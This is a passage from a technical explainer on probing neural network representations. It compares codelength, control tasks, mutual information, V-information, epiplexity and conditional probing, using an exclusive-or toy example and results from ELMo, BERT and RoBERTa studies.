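| 3–4 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 5–8 | 1.66 | 2.34 | 6.00 |
| 9–16 | 2.10 | 3.32 | 8.00 |
| Total | 6.93 | 9.66 | 18.17 |

With the easy rule, the probe has seen each value of the bit once after the first block. It assigns the right label a probability of 2/3, so each label in the second block takes log₂(3/2), or 0.58, bits to encode. With random labels per word, the second block contains two new words, and their labels take a full bit each. The coin flips take more than the 16 bits of the uniform code because the probe fits coincidences. For example, after seeing the label 0 twice with the stored bit 1, it assigns a probability of only 1/4 to each of the two 1s that follow, which take 2 bits each.

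After all 16 examples, the probes for the easy rule and for the random word labels would both get every answer right, but their codelengths differ. Alice could tell Bob which feature to count with one extra bit, so the choice of feature changes the codelength little.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, combines the online code with control tasks. It counts a probe as selective only if the probe fails to compress the control labels at all. A probe can meet this requirement when the labels are coin flips, but random labels attached to repeated words do compress, here from 16 bits to 9.66.

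### The codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is the layer of word vectors. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in kilobits:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
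| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, probe accuracy differs by less than six points between the real tags and the control labels, but the variational code for the control labels is more than five times as long. Training with the variational code also cut the probes' two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

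On layer 0, the control task has higher accuracy than real tagging but a longer code. Its accuracy is higher because a control label depends only on the word, so the word vectors determine it, while a real tag can also depend on context, which the word vectors don't contain. The longer code shows that the probe had to learn the control labels word by word. Accuracy and codelength therefore measure different things here, although Voita and Titov describe the codelength as correct and the accuracy as wrong.

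For the real tags, layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2. This agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity, which favoured layer 2. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength also favours layer 2, by 509 to 385 kilobits. The disagreement therefore comes from subtracting the control task, and measuring in bits doesn't settle which layer is better.

The codelength results were stable across codes, probe sizes and starting weights. The two codes ranked the layers in the same order, although Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much worse than online codes. Voita and Titov also tried ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the ten, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. Changing the random seed for the starting weights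 reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, from 97.48% and 97.31% to 97.38% and 97.48%, while the codelengths clearly separated the layers with both seeds.

But all ten probes were MLPs, so this doesn't show that codelength is independent of the type of probe. On Network A from the exclusive-or example, which stores only the two bits, a linear probe needs at least 1 bit per label however much data it gets, while an MLP needs almost none once it has learned the rule.

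Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. They used seven tasks and a different probe, so these codelengths aren't comparable with those in the table. For parts of speech, the probe on layer 1 was 97.8% accurate with the trained network and 95.7% with the untrained one. The variational codes were 209 and 273 kilobits, and the online codes were 192 and 294. The trained network had the shorter code in nearly every comparison. One exception was layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained one.

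They conclude that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one. Their variational codes for parts of speech don't support this. Compression rises from 23.4 for the word vectors to 41.4 in the untrained network and 54.0 in layer 1 of the trained one. Compared with the word vectors, the untrained network shortens the code by 210 kilobits and the trained one by 274. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words thus shortens the code a great deal, so a short code should still be compared with the code from an untrained network.

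### Dependence on the amount of data and the prior

Codelength depends on the size of the dataset, and the ranking of two representations can change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a change when predicting part-of-speech tags from ELMo's layers. Layer 0 had the shortest online code with 461 words, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but its code was 76% longer than layer 1's with 474,838 words.

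They also give a theoretical example based on parity, which extends exclusive-or to many bits. The input is a string of random bits, and the label indicates whether a fixed, unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. One representation contains only a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other contains the raw string.

Suppose the string has 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong 11% of the time. Given the noisy label, encoding each true label takes about 0.5 bits, no matter how much data the probe gets. Given the raw string, a probe that solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each of 100 independent examples and none after that. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter total code only up to about 200 examples. This is a problem for using codelength to tell reading out from computing, because beyond that point the raw string gives the shorter code, even though the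 probe has to compute the answer from it and the noisy label is already an imperfect copy of the answer.

Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length instead:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

L(i) is the expected log loss of a probe trained on i examples, and ε is the loss that the experimenter accepts as solving the task. Once the probe's loss reaches ε, further data adds nothing to the surplus. In the parity example, if ε is 0.1 bits, the surplus is about 90 bits for the raw string and infinite for the noisy label, because a probe on the noisy label never reaches that loss. If ε is 0.6 bits, the surplus is about 40 bits for the raw string and close to zero for the noisy label. The ranking of the two representations no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on ε, which the experimenter has to state and defend.

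On the large ELMo dataset, with the tolerance ε set to 0.1, layer 2's surplus was about 2.6 times layer 1's, and layer 0 never reached the tolerance. On the 461 words, no layer reached it, so the method gave only lower bounds and could not rank the layers. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measure still depends on the probe and how it learns.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace ε with the final model's loss on test data. Their excess description length is the online codelength minus n times that test loss, which an experimenter can calculate from ordinary training records. They developed it to study whether fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. This is close to the question of whether a probe reads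 out information or computes it.

Donoway and colleagues argue that random labels should give an excess near zero, because training on them can't improve the test loss. This assumes the model's predictions stay close to uniform. In the coin-flip column above they don't, and the excess is 18.17 − 16 = 2.17 bits. Donoway and colleagues also stress that changing the training method, for example by raising the learning rate, changes the result. They regard this as a strength, since some methods do extract information from data more efficiently. For a probing experiment, it means part of the codelength describes the training method and not the network.

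The variational code has a similar weakness in its prior. If the prior already favours the right weights, describing the probe takes almost no bits. The experimenter can reduce this problem by fixing the prior before seeing the labels and using the same one for all representations. Besides, no prior can give every rule a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the general limit that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. There are 2^1000 ways to assign one of two labels to each of 1,000 examples, but at most 2^900 predictors with descriptions of up to 900 bits. If the labels are random, the chance that any of these predictors fits them all is therefore at most 1 in 2^100.

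### A short rule can take a long time to run

Codelength distinguishes reading out the exclusive-or from computing it, which the MLP's accuracy did not. Network B stores the exclusive-or itself, so a counting probe needs to learn labels for only two values. On Network A, it has to learn a label for each of the four combinations of the two bits, which takes the same codelength as learning labels for four words. With the same 16-example schedule, the online code takes 6.93 bits on Network B and 9.66 on Network A.

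However, the difference stays small as the data grows. If the probe retrains after every label, encoding the m labels of a feature value that always comes with the same label takes log₂(m + 1) bits. For 100,000 examples, Network B takes 2 × log₂ 50,001, or about 31 bits, and Network A takes 4 × log₂ 25,001, or about 58 bits. The uniform code takes 100,000 bits. Both results look like nearly perfect readouts, so an experimenter who had only Network A would have no reason to suspect that the probe was computing the answer.

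The gap is small because codelength includes the bits needed to learn a rule but not the computation needed to run it. Suppose a network stores 1,000 bits and the label is the exclusive-or of all of them. A probe can loop through the bits, applying the same MLP with two hidden units to the result so far and the next bit. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* mentions one possible description length, the number of parameters times the bits used to store each. By that measure, the looped probe is no longer than the probe for two bits, although it runs its MLP 999 times. Even if Alice had to tell Bob how many times to repeat a step, specifying a million repetitions would add only about 20 bits. Similarly, a short program that solves puzzles by trying every possibility would have a short codelength as a probe on activations that contain only the puzzle.

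The usual probes avoid the extreme cases because an MLP does the same limited amount of arithmetic on every example. Gradient descent might also fail to find the looped rule, which would make the online code long. But both safeguards come from the choice of probe and training method, since the codelength formula doesn't limit how much computation a probe can do.

### Guessing an opponent's strategy

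*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used codelength to argue that its probes read out language models' own inferences. The models played a simple game repeatedly against an opponent with a hidden type, and linear probes predicted the type from the activations at the prompt's last token.

In the one-step version, the prompt describes two types of opponent that choose between two actions with different frequencies. The model has to estimate the opponent's frequencies from past rounds and find the closer match. In the two-step version, each type has one set of frequencies for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model has to make two estimates and combine them. For the larger models, the probe's accuracy was above 75% in the one-step version and below 65% in the two-step version, where guessing gives 50%.

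Sobotka and colleagues also tried an MLP with two hidden layers, in case the activations contained the two-step answer in a form that a linear probe can't use. Its accuracy fell in the same way. The prompt contained enough evidence, since newer models that could reason in writing before answering did better on the two-step version than on the one-step version. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models hadn't combined the evidence by the time they chose an action, and that the MLP couldn't learn to combine it from about 2,600 training games.

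They also calculated the online code. In the early layers, compression was about 1, no better than the uniform code. It peaked at 1.85 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.82 for Qwen3 32B and 1.20 for gpt-oss-20B. With two equally likely types, a compression of 1.85 means about 0.54 bits per label. Sobotka and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes recover information present in the activations rather than fitting the labels themselves.

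Compression makes memorising an unlikely explanation, because each block contains labels that the probe hasn't seen, but it doesn't rule out a probe that learns to compute the match between past rounds and the described frequencies. The codelength was also calculated only for the one-step version. A codelength for the two-step version would show whether the answer was harder to learn or couldn't be learned from the available data.

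The comparison with the game information is stronger evidence. A linear predictor trained on the past actions, payoffs and described strategies stayed near chance when predicting the opponent's type. The linear probe on the activations did much better, so the network must have done some nonlinear processing before the probe. An untrained network can also do some nonlinear processing, as the random unit in the exclusive-or example did, so probing one would be a useful further comparison.

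### Can a probe store all the answers?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, argue by counting bits that their probe is too small to have learned its tasks without the network's knowledge. They tested whether language models represent the answers to logic and mathematics problems before writing any reasoning. Besides a linear classifier on the final layer, their probe includes trained vectors for a few special tokens used to pose the question and a small trained adjustment to the model's other word vectors. The rest of the network stays frozen.

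The argument assumes N random labels with two equally likely values, about which the network knows nothing. If the trained parameters can hold at most P bits, the probe's predictions can't contain more than P bits about the labels. Predictions with an accuracy a contain at least 1 − H(a) bits per label, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the uncertainty that remains. Therefore N(1 − H(a)) can't exceed P. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the expected accuracy:

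expected accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

With 20,000 labels and 1,000 bits of capacity, for example, the limit on training accuracy is about 63%. Higher accuracy would imply that the network had contributed information.

The limit is useful only if P is small, because it reaches 100% when P is about 0.72N. For 20,000 labels, the size of the largest training sets in the study, that is 14,400 bits. Qwen2.5-7B, the study's main model, has 3,584 activations at each position, so even one 16-bit weight per activation takes about 57,000 bits to store, four times as many, before counting the trained tokens. The probe's effective capacity may be much lower than its storage size, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate it. One way to estimate it would be to use the first term of the variational code, the number of bits needed to encode the weights.

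A bigger problem is that the counting argument assumes random labels. The answer to a logic puzzle follows from its text, so a short solver can produce all 20,000 answers without storing any of them. Even a hard task can have labels that take few bits to describe, so the argument doesn't rule out a probe that has learned a rule for solving the puzzles. The limit also applies to accuracy on the training data, whereas the reported scores come from new problems, where memorised answers wouldn't help.

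Zhang and colleagues also applied the probe to a network with random weights. They report that it did little better than always guessing the most common answer. This is true for most tasks, but not for a multiple-choice task in which a chain of statements such as "All S are Q" determines how two terms are related. Guessing gives 25% on that task, but the probe on the random network scored 57% on the easy version, 55% on the medium and 35% on the hard. On the pre-trained model, it scored 100%, 100% and 89%.

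A shortcut probably explains part of this. If every statement is needed for the conclusion, a "not" in any of them makes the conclusion negative, and a "there exists" limits it to at least one case. A probe could choose among the four answers by detecting these words, without following the chain. The hard version adds irrelevant statements, which make the words less reliable clues, and the random network scores much closer to chance on it. The pre-trained model's lead shows that its training helped, but much of its score on the easier versions may not require a chain of reasoning.

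## How much can a reader with limited computation use?

Unlike codelength, V-information is defined with a limit on how much a probe can compute. The need for this limit is clearest with Claude Shannon's older measure, mutual information, which has none.

### A reader without limits

The uncertainty in a label Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the activations R and can draw every conclusion that follows from them. Mutual information is the difference:

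I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The data processing inequality states that applying a function f to the activations can't increase it:

I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

A reader with unlimited computation who has a representation R can calculate any function of it, f(R), so f(R) gives that reader no new information. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the answer than the input does. This limit applies to a layer as a whole. The activations at a single word can gain information about its part of speech from neighbouring words, but they can't hold more of it than the whole sentence does.

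If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations at every layer have the same mutual information with any given property of the input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a representation that replaces each sentence with a unique whole number. This representation has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language model BERT, though BERT's activations are far more useful.

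### The case for the strongest probe

Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between activations and a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this estimate the purpose of probing and concludes that experimenters should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

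Their argument compares a probe's probabilities q with the true probabilities p of the labels given the activations. The probe's average log loss is

log loss = H(Y | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is never negative, so the log loss is at least H(Y | R), and

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the tags at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a log loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe would have given a lower figure for the same activations. Network A from the exclusive-or example stores two bits but not their exclusive-or. The best linear probe for the exclusive-or gives a bound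 of 0 bits there, while an MLP gives the correct value of 1 bit.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because mutual information does not distinguish between the two. Anyone who prefers simple probes must therefore want something other than an estimate of mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of human language ability, as in learning words. This objection is weaker, because selectivity concerns what the probe memorises, and a word list stored in the probe is not evidence that the network stores one.

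However, the same reasoning undermines probing. If BERT's activations determine the sentence, they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on their definition, looking for syntax in the activations is nonsensical, since we know the answer in advance.

### Control functions in eleven languages

As an alternative to control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions. The experimenter keeps the real labels and applies a function c that discards part of the activations, for example by replacing them with the identity of the word. The gain is what the discarded part contributed:

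gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R))

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels and changing the representations are equivalent controls when the change is random. Replacing activations with word identities is not random, so the gain over this control has a different meaning. With perfect probes, it would be the information that the rest of a sentence provides about a word's tag once the word is known. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every network that preserves its input.

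Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. One of their baselines was fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. These are four of the results for parts of speech, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Log loss, BERT | Log loss, fastText | Estimated gain |
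|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to its head, it was positive in all eleven. The largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the labels' entropy.

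The true gain from BERT over fastText can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The Turkish probes were trained on about 38,000 labelled words, evidently too few for them to learn to extract from BERT what the fastText vectors provide directly. The estimates therefore measure what these probes could learn from these data, not mutual information. Even a positive estimate may be too high, because the difference between two lower bounds need not be a lower bound.

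Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT might make syntax easier to extract. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but don't define it themselves. Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing was always about ease of extraction. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the decrypted version is more useful to a reader. In their view, the data processing inequality shows that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information, not that probing is meaningless.

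### The definition of V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information for a reader who can use only certain predictors, which form the predictive family V. Each predictor f in V maps an input x to a probability distribution f[x] over the possible labels, and returns a distribution f[∅] when it receives no input.

The family V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If some predictor in V returns a distribution P for some input, V must also contain a predictor that returns P whatever the input is, and also when there is no input. The reader can then always ignore the input. A linear probe ignores the input when its weights are all zero and only its constants remain.

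The reader's remaining uncertainty is the conditional V-entropy:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The average covers the whole distribution of inputs and labels, not a sample. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach as closely as one likes. Without an input, the uncertainty is

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)

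and V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

In a probing experiment, X is the activations and V is the chosen class of probes. V-information is how much the activations reduce the lowest log loss these probes can achieve.

Optional ignorance prevents this amount from being negative. The reader can ignore the input and choose the same distribution it would choose without one, so the loss need not rise. Suppose instead that V had only one predictor, which gives each label probability 0.5 without an input, but with an input gives probability 0.9 to the label that matches the bit b₁. The correct label, the exclusive-or of b₁ and b₂, matches b₁ half the time, so the loss with the input would be 1.74 bits and the "information" would be −0.74 bits. A linear probe without constants can also break the condition, because with zero weights it can only give all labels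 the same probability.

Enlarging V can lower the two entropies but not raise them. If the smaller family can already return any fixed distribution, H_V(Y | ∅) stays the same, so V-information can rise but not fall.

### From mutual information to R²

If V contains every possible predictor, the best predictor returns the true probabilities. Both V-entropies then equal the corresponding Shannon entropies, so V-information equals mutual information. Pimentel's argument for using the strongest probe is also an argument for making V as large as possible.

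Linear regression corresponds to a much smaller family. Suppose Y is a number and each predictor returns a normal distribution with variance 1/2, whose mean is a linear function of the input. Apart from a constant, −ln of the probability density is then the squared error. V-information, measured in nats (units of 1.44 bits), is the reduction in average squared error:

I_V(X → Y) = R² × variance of Y

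If Y has variance 1, V-information is simply R², the share of the variance that the regression explains.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that V-information is a lower bound on mutual information. This is true for the usual classification probes, which can match the label frequencies without an input, but not for every family of predictors. The predictors in the regression family assume a variance of 1/2. If X and Y are jointly normal, R² is 0.5 and Y has a variance of 100, these predictors do very badly without the input and much better with it. The V-information is then 50 nats, or about 72 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.5 bits. Changing the units of Y would also change the V-information. Comparing V-information across families therefore makes most sense when their uncertainty without the input is the same.

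### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of computation with RSA, an encryption method that uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. A reader with unlimited computation could work out the private key from the public one, so a text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. If V contains ordinary language-processing functions, however, the encrypted text X gives almost no V-information about the label Y, and its decrypted version t(X) gives more:

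I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

The data processing inequality thus fails for V-information. A network's layers can act like the decryption function t. They can't add mutual information about an object in an image, for example, but they can turn the pixels into features from which a linear probe can identify the object.

V-information also depends on direction, whereas I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X). Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A smaller example uses linear readers. Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if X is 0 or 3, and 0 otherwise. A logistic probe that predicts Y from X does best with zero weight, because high and low values of X are each equally likely to have either label, so I_V(X → Y) is 0. In the opposite direction, knowing Y leaves two possible values of X, and a linear probe with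 a softmax can give each a probability of one half. I_V(Y → X) is therefore 1 bit, the same as the mutual information.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to put video frames in order using the V-information between them. The videos showed two handwritten digits that moved by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and it could not be used to order them. For V, they used a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel. Nearby frames gave more V-information about each other than distant ones, and the method could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

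### What a sample can guarantee

Experimenters have to estimate V-information from N examples. The empirical estimate uses the same formula, but averages over the sample and takes the predictors that fit it best. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, provided that every log-probability in the family lies between −B and B. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

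4 R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. Its role is similar to that of a control task. For many families R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but for a family that can fit any labels in the sample, R_N is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Estimators of mutual information are less reliable in high dimensions. For example, the estimate from one popular method can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at once.

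The bound is loose in practice. Xu and colleagues calculate it for linear predictors of limited size with normal errors. If inputs and targets have a length of at most 1, the bound for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence is about 0.35 nats. The V-information itself can't exceed 0.5 nats in this case, so the bound guarantees very little. With a million examples, the bound falls to 0.035 nats. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best predictor for the sample, which isn't certain for an MLP.

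V-information doesn't depend on the amount of data. It describes the best predictor in the family, even if finding that predictor would take a billion examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier argument's conclusion about BERT unintuitive. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, they revise the argument to account for the amount of data, and measure ease of extraction by what a learner can predict after a given number of examples. The learner starts with prior beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. Their Bayesian mutual information is the learner's log loss without the activations minus its log loss with them.

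Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a learner with wrong beliefs may predict worse after an observation than before it. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner starts out believing they will land the same way with probability 2/3. Its average loss in predicting the first coin is 1 bit before it sees the second and 1.085 bits after, so the information is −0.085 bits. With enough data and under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the V-information of the family of beliefs the learner started with. Pimentel and Cotterell also found that, with very few labelled examples, a probe given BERT's large activation vectors made worse predictions than it would have from the label frequencies alone. The negative gain in Turkish is the same kind of problem, but this measure allows negative values.

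### The two bits again

For the exclusive-or of two fair bits, the mutual information is 1 bit both in Network A and in Network B, which stores the answer as a third number.

Without an input, the best prediction for either kind of probe is 0.5, so H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest log loss that the probes can reach or approach. For logistic probes, it is 1 bit on Network A and 0 on Network B. For MLPs with two hidden units, it is 0 on both networks.

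| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V-information, logistic probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| V-information, MLPs with two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Network B's third number is a function of Network A's activations, so calculating it adds no mutual information. It adds 1 bit of V-information for a logistic reader but none for the MLP reader, which can do the calculation itself. V-information therefore distinguishes the two networks only if the reader can't compute the exclusive-or. Choosing such a reader is easy here because we know which computation it must be unable to do.

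### "Already present" for whom?

On this account, whether an answer is already present in a network depends on both the activations and the reader. The definition works for any family that satisfies optional ignorance, so the experimenter has to choose one. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say the choice should rest on reasons from outside the theory. They also developed a conditional version of V-information, which measures what activations add to a baseline.

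The choice of reader matters for methods that try to make decisions fairer by removing information about race or gender from a representation. These methods train the representation until an opposing network can no longer predict the sensitive attribute. Xu and colleagues tested such representations on three datasets with other families of neural networks. The kind of network used in training could extract little about the attribute, but other kinds often extracted more.

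High V-information also doesn't mean that a system uses its input well. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems that receive the same informative bit. Both have 1 bit of V-information about the correct answer for the same family of predictors, but one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time. V-information describes the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one the system uses.

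Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the abilities of language models in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A maths problem with a single answer determines that answer, so a model that preserves the problem already has all the possible mutual information with the answer. Training can still make the answer usable by a limited reader. They measure a related quantity, the accuracy a model can reach through further training of a specified kind and length. Two stages of the model OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, but after the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one and 55% from the other. Rewards for correct answers also supply information, so Mao and colleagues also ran experiments with random rewards, where any gains can't come from feedback about the right answers.

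### Are two representations the same?

The choice of reader also affects whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure how well maps from a family V can turn one representation into another:

similarity from Z₁ to Z₂ = 1 − (lowest mean squared error of a map from Z₁ to Z₂) / (variance of Z₂)

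They calculate this in both directions and keep the lower value. For Networks A and B, a linear map with constants predicts A from B perfectly by dropping the third number. From A to B, it copies the two bits, but its best prediction for their exclusive-or is always 0.5. Each of B's three numbers has variance 1/4, so the map explains two thirds of the total variance and the similarity is 2/3. With an MLP as the map, the similarity is 1.

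A larger family of maps can never give a lower similarity, because it includes the smaller family's maps. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks. They compared three families: rotations and reflections, the same maps with a change of scale, and general linear maps with an added constant. For the simpler networks, the second family's scores agreed closely with two standard similarity measures, centered kernel alignment (R² = 0.94) and representational similarity analysis (R² = 0.91). Users of those measures don't have to specify a reader, but the correlations suggest that choosing either measure implicitly chooses one. The study didn't include transformers, so the agreement may not hold for language models.

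### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes V-entropy for limiting the time a predictor takes to run but not the time it takes to find. Suppose all messages in the RSA example use the same key. A program with the private key built in can then decrypt them quickly. If V contained every predictor that runs at least that fast, it would include this program, and the encrypted text would have as much V-information about its topic as the plain text, even if no one could find the key. Xu and colleagues avoid this by restricting V to language-processing functions, but a family of large MLPs may still contain an excellent probe that no feasible training would produce.

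They propose a measure for whole datasets that divides the information into structure and randomness. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, take the program P* that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity, the structure that a reader with this time limit can extract. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the reader. This is the two-part codelength with a time limit added, so a short program can no longer run indefinitely. When Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks, the limit covers both training and use.

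Pseudorandom number generators show how measures for a reader with limited computation differ from Shannon's. A generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. The string's Shannon entropy is no larger than the seed's, because the seed determines the whole string. But for a reader who can't break the generator, nearly every bit of the string counts as random, and the epiplexity is close to zero.

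Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. Since the first row determines the last, a reader with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about the last row under any rule. Under rule 15, the models soon learned the simple pattern, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the rows were entirely random to them. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and steadily and extracted much more structure than under the other two rules, although all three rules are equally short.

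A reader with more computation can extract less structure. In another experiment with rule 54, one type of model predicted the final row directly and another worked through the intermediate rows. With small computing budgets, the direct model did better, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it at every step, so it no longer needed the longer list of patterns.

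## Does the probe find more than the input already gives away?

V-information measures how much better a probe can predict the answer with the activations than with no information about the input. But the input alone usually reveals part of the answer, as a word often reveals its part of speech. To find out what the network added, an experimenter has to compare the activations with a simpler baseline, such as the text itself or the word embeddings (the fixed vectors that represent words before the network processes the sentence).

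### Conditional probing

The obvious method is to train one probe on the activations R and another on the baseline B, and subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can be negative even when the activations contain exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Suppose B is the word embeddings, and R encodes a word's part of speech only when the word can have more than one. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the probe on R would score worse than the probe on B.

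In conditional probing, both probes get the baseline. The first receives B and R joined into one long vector, and the second receives B joined to a row of zeros:

conditional gain = score from [B; R] − score from [B; 0]

If the score is the negative log loss, the gain estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

As with ordinary V-information, this can't be negative if the probes can ignore either part of their input. An MLP with a frozen random first layer can't ignore either part, because that layer mixes B and R before they reach any trainable weights.

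Suppose there are four labels, one for each outcome of two fair coin flips. The baseline contains only the first flip, and the activations contain only the second. A linear probe gets 1 bit about the label from either one alone, so subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score gives 0. The probe gets 2 bits from both together, so the conditional gain is 1 bit.

In the exclusive-or example, the natural baseline is the raw bits b₁ and b₂:

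| Reader | Information from the raw bits | Gain from Network A | Gain from Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| MLP with two hidden units | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The MLP's perfect accuracy on Network A no longer counts as evidence, since the MLP does just as well from the input alone. But the MLP also gains nothing from Network B, which did compute the answer, because conditional gain excludes any work the probe could have done itself. The logistic probe's gain of 1 bit shows that something between the input and the activations computed the exclusive-or. Training need not be responsible, since the untrained network with one lucky random unit would give the same gain.

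### Part of speech in the late layers

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model with an embedding layer and twelve further layers. They used linear probes and took the embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives the gains in bits, calculated from their published log losses, for the best layer and the last:

| Property | Separate scores: best layer | Separate scores: last layer | Conditional: best layer | Conditional: last layer |
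|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

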